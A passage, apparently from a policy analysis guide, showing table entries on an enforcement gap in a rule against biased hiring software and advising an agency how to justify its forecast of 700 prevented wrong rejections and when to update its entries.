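| Assumed safeguards | No employer tests for bias; general discrimination law applies | When employers' practices change |
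| Gap | Rule: in force. Enforcement: none. Redress: applicants can sue but rarely learn that software rejected them | When the law, the inspectors' budget or access to the courts changes |
| Priority | High: inspectors would cost $600,000 a year and prevent about 700 wrong rejections, worth $4.2 million in pay | When any other field changes |

The figure of 700 is a forecast, so the agency should state its basis, such as results from another city that enforces the same rule. It should also compare the inspectors with other options, including a ban on the software and a duty to tell applicants why they were rejected.

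The agency can change the enforcement entry the day the inspectors start work, but it should leave the likelihood at 1 in 200 until it has checked a new sample. If the inspectors are ineffective, the sample will show that applicants are no better off. If they succeed and a later council proposes repeal, the agency can state in the priority entry that up to 700 more people a year may lose a job offer.
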